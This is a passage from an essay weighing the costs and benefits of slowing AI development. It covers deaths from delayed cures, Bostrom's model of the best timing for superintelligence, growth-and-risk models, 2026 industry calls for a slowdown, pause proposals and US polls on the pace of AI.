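| Infectious disease | 7 million | 6.7 million | 1.7 million |
| Child deaths above the rich-country rate | 4 million | 4 million | 1 million |

Adding the rows would count some deaths twice, since many poor children die of pneumonia, diarrhoea or malaria.

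Delaying a remedy does not cause fewer deaths just because the remedy would have reached patients slowly. Suppose a remedy takes twenty years to reach everyone, with another 5% of patients getting it each year. If it starts a year late, coverage is 5 percentage points lower in each of those twenty years. That adds up to one full year of preventable deaths, the same total as if everyone had been due to receive the remedy at once.

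Slower drug design may delay treatment by less than the full slowdown if hospitals are preparing to deliver the drug on a separate schedule. Suppose that AI takes two years to design a cancer drug and trials take four more, but hospitals won't have the staff and equipment to give it until year eight. A one-year delay in the design wouldn't delay treatment at all, and a three-year delay would delay treatment by only one year.

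For some diseases, the main problem is already getting treatment to patients. Tuberculosis, HIV and malaria together kill about 2.5 million people a year, although drugs can cure tuberculosis and malaria and control HIV. Slower discovery would add few deaths from these diseases, unless better AI would have found something much easier to deliver, such as a single-dose vaccine. Slower discovery would matter more for cancer, because many advanced cancers have no cure anywhere.

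Scientists could also keep using existing models during a slowdown in building more advanced ones. The three-month column may therefore be a better estimate than the one-year column for a one-year slowdown, but nobody has measured *d*. Even a three-month delay would cause more deaths than most difficulties of adjustment could justify, just as delaying the post-war fall in mortality would have. Gradualists have a stronger case for measures that don't affect medicine, such as a temporary tax on technology that replaces office workers.

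### State risks and step risks

The calculation so far leaves out any danger created by moving faster. Nick Bostrom, who co-developed the reversal test, distinguished two kinds of risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, so it grows with the time people spend in it. A step risk comes from making a particular change, and it ends when the change is complete.

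A hospital that has to move its patients out of a wing with faulty wiring faces two kinds of risk. A fire could start on any night they stay, and this state risk is a reason to move them soon. Moving someone in intensive care is also dangerous, and nurses who hurry make more mistakes, so the step risk is a reason to take time. But if further preparation can't make the move any safer, waiting only adds more nights in the old wing.

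*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) applies the distinction to advanced AI. In the model, people should wait as long as another year of safety work lowers the step risk by more than that year adds in state risk. Suppose launching a superintelligence today carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year. If the world's other dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 22 years, by which time the launch risk has fallen to 1%. If they carry 0.3% a year, the best wait is about 11 years, and people should accept a launch risk of 3%. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

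McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, similarly concluded that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively low.

The transitional world has both kinds of risk. If courts can't enforce new kinds of contract, people suffer every year until they can, which is a reason to get through the transition quickly. Passing a pension law is a step, and legislators may write a better law with more time. A country might therefore do best to prepare slowly and then change fast, rather than spread the whole change over more years.

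### When should people want superintelligence?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked when people alive today should want superintelligence, if all that matters is how long and how well they live. He compared developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is more than six times the number who die of cancer. Bostrom used the total because he assumed that superintelligence could defeat ageing as well as cancer.

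In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, their yearly risk of dying stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them an average of 1,400 years. Launching immediately then gives people more expected years of life than never launching, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

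The more useful version lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best wait, in years, is

*t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]*

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, *m₀* is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1 in 40), and *m₁* is the rate with it (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

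| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If research cuts the risk very quickly, people don't need to wait long. If research barely reduces it, they gain little by waiting.

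Bostrom concluded that the best delay is usually modest, but the answer can depend heavily on how people value time. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay in the basic version of his model is zero. It becomes 29 years if people care 3% less about each successive year. It drops back to zero if life with superintelligence is also twice as good, then rises to 4.4 years if the later years of a very long life also matter somewhat less to people.

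The model has no term for the difficulty of adjusting, and adding one would hardly change the main results. Suppose the first ten years after the launch were so disorienting that people valued them half as much as other years. They would lose the equivalent of five years out of 1,400. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same bad decade would cancel a quarter of the gain. In the model, how much a difficult transition matters depends mostly on how much longer people expect to live afterwards.

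A more detailed version assumes that researchers can make a system safer much faster once they have it to work on. The best plan is then often what Bostrom summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": build the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely.

Bostrom also noted that waiting for superintelligence does less harm if medicine improves first. If people could expect age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, they might do better to wait 50 years for it. This gives gradualists a reason to want fast medical progress, because the sooner existing AI tools help to cure diseases, the fewer people would die as a result of a slower pace elsewhere.

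In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation leaves out things ordinary people want, including "to live in a world which they understand." This is very close to the worry about unfamiliar transitions. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but said he was working out the implications of one moral view, which he would not endorse as the whole truth. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom took the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom had written that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

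### Can faster growth be safer?

Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead asked how the speed of technological progress affects the chance that civilisation survives in the long run. In their first model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The total risk is

*X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ v(A) dA*

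where *δ(A)* is the yearly risk at that level and *v(A)* is how fast technology passes through it. The chance of survival is *e^(−X)*. Suppose the world has to cross a dangerous stretch of technology that carries a risk of 1% a year, and is safe afterwards. If the crossing takes 50 years, the chance of survival is 61%, and if it takes 25, the chance is 78%. If progress stops halfway, the risk continues every year and a catastrophe will eventually happen.

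This result depends on the world becoming safer later, which is an assumption in the first model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model gives a reason to expect it. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they are willing to spend more on safety. Risk can then rise at first and fall later, as pollution has in some countries, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

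The result also requires everything that affects safety to speed up together, or policy to respond well when it doesn't. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what can go wrong with an example that closely resembles asymmetric acceleration. In it, protective measures improve with the calendar and not with technology, so the yearly risk is

*δ(t) = A(t) ÷ (1 + t)²*

If technology grows as *(1 + t)^0.5*, the total risk is finite and civilisation could survive, but if it grows as *(1 + t)^1.5*, the total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The case for speed is therefore much weaker if treaties, inspections and courts improve at a rate that doesn't depend on technology.

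A slower pace lowers total step risk only if dangerous experiments become riskier when more of them happen in the same year. If each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, the pace makes no difference to the total. But if the yearly risk rises with the square of the number of experiments that year, a hundred experiments spread over ten years give 10 × 10², or 1,000 units of risk, while the same hundred in five years give 5 × 20², or 2,000. The case for gradual institutional change similarly depended on large gaps doing disproportionate harm.

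Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded in the latest version of their paper that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate may have an upper limit if risk rises disproportionately with the pace of experiments. Their paper is therefore a strong argument against permanent stagnation, but it does not show that the fastest possible growth is best.

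Critics of an earlier draft doubted that wealth would make people safer. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the draft attributed the danger to consumption, when new technology is the more plausible source. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer model avoids this problem. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. This objection is harder to answer, because the second model has a single planner choosing for everyone.

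### Who could slow AI down?

In January 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable." Amodei argued that if one company stopped, others would build the technology almost as soon, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. But Amodei saw a path to "a slight moderation," in which democracies deny those countries advanced chips for a few years and use the lead to build AI more carefully.

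By September, Amodei wanted more than that. He called for a global slowdown days after an employee quit Anthropic over safety concerns, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei had warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, as Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

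Amodei expected that progress "will still seem fast" after a slowdown, and a rough calculation supports this. If companies halved the pace shown in METR's best-known plot, AI time horizons would double every eight months instead of every four, still nearly tripling each year. That is only slightly slower than the seven-month doubling MacAskill and Moorhouse used to forecast a century of progress in a decade.

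The agreement did not settle how to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described carrying it out as harder than reaching it, and within days ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over whether to coordinate at all. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared it would give China an advantage.

A single company can delay a model without anyone's permission. Bostrom considers such a delay relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when competitors catch up. But he estimated that the leading company would be only a few months ahead. A few months can be very useful for testing a model but do little for workers. Americans have left routine jobs at a rate of 2.7% a year, so a six-month delay would give only about 1.3% of the people in those jobs time to move.

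In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if they refused. The letter mentioned safety and giving society a chance to adapt. The leading companies did not stop. Most advocates of a pause want governments to impose a longer one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, want a global ban with no end date. They would also restrict both the computers that advanced AI needs and research into better algorithms.

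A global ban could last long enough for schools, courts and pensions to catch up, but it would need close enforcement. Bostrom worries that such a ban could become permanent and its enforcement oppressive. With weak enforcement, work could move to secret programmes or to the least cooperative countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might also jump ahead suddenly when the pause ended. People would then face a more abrupt change than if they had never paused, and they would have lost the chance to get used to weaker systems first. Bostrom did not estimate how likely these outcomes are.

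Governments have more control over how quickly people adopt AI than over how quickly companies improve it. They already approve drugs, license drivers and decide who may practise medicine. Polanyi's claim that a government can often influence how fast a change happens is therefore more plausible for AI in hospitals and lorries than for AI research. Governments can also set different speeds for different uses. A government could speed up approval of cancer drugs while requiring a long notice period before layoffs, though the notice rule would do nothing about the dangers that prompted Amodei's call.

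### What does the public want?

In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said "too quickly", compared with 54% of Republicans.

Other polls found similar results before the companies called for a slowdown. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in February, 63% of respondents thought the pace was too fast and only 2% thought it was too slow. In a mid-year YouGov poll (2026), majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed that it was too fast.

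People can say AI is developing too fast for very different reasons. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving lorries, which is a familiar harm. About eight in ten adults in the poll wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to give high priority to protecting workers. The poll does not show how many were worried about questions they would not know how to answer.

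None of these findings shows whether people who endorse AI's goals also endorse its speed. The closest evidence is from the September poll, in which about half of adults rated promoting technological innovation as highly important and 64% thought AI was moving too fast, so at least one in seven must have held both views. But innovation serves many goals, and someone can want less of it in offices and more in hospitals. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were divided about AI's effect on health care, while more of them expected harm than good in education and in their daily lives. Those are expectations about what AI will do, and they don't show how soon people want a disease cured.

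People may not be weighing the benefits of speed as Bostrom does. He argued that the old and the sick should generally prefer superintelligence sooner, because they are less likely to live long enough to benefit from it later. But in the YouGov poll, only 18% of people aged 45 and over thought the pace was about right, compared with 28% of younger adults. Older people may doubt that the cures will come, or care more about their grandchildren's safety than about living longer. All of these polls surveyed Americans, while many of the people who would lose most from a delay live in much poorer countries.

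Researchers could separate the goal from the speed by first asking people whether they want a particular end state, such as a world with very few cancer deaths. They could then ask those who do whether they would rather reach it in five years or twenty, and tell them how many deaths and lost jobs to expect in each case. East Germans faced a similar choice in March 1990, when most voters wanted unification and the main parties offered different speeds. They chose without a good estimate of the job losses, and people answering a survey about AI would have the same difficulty.
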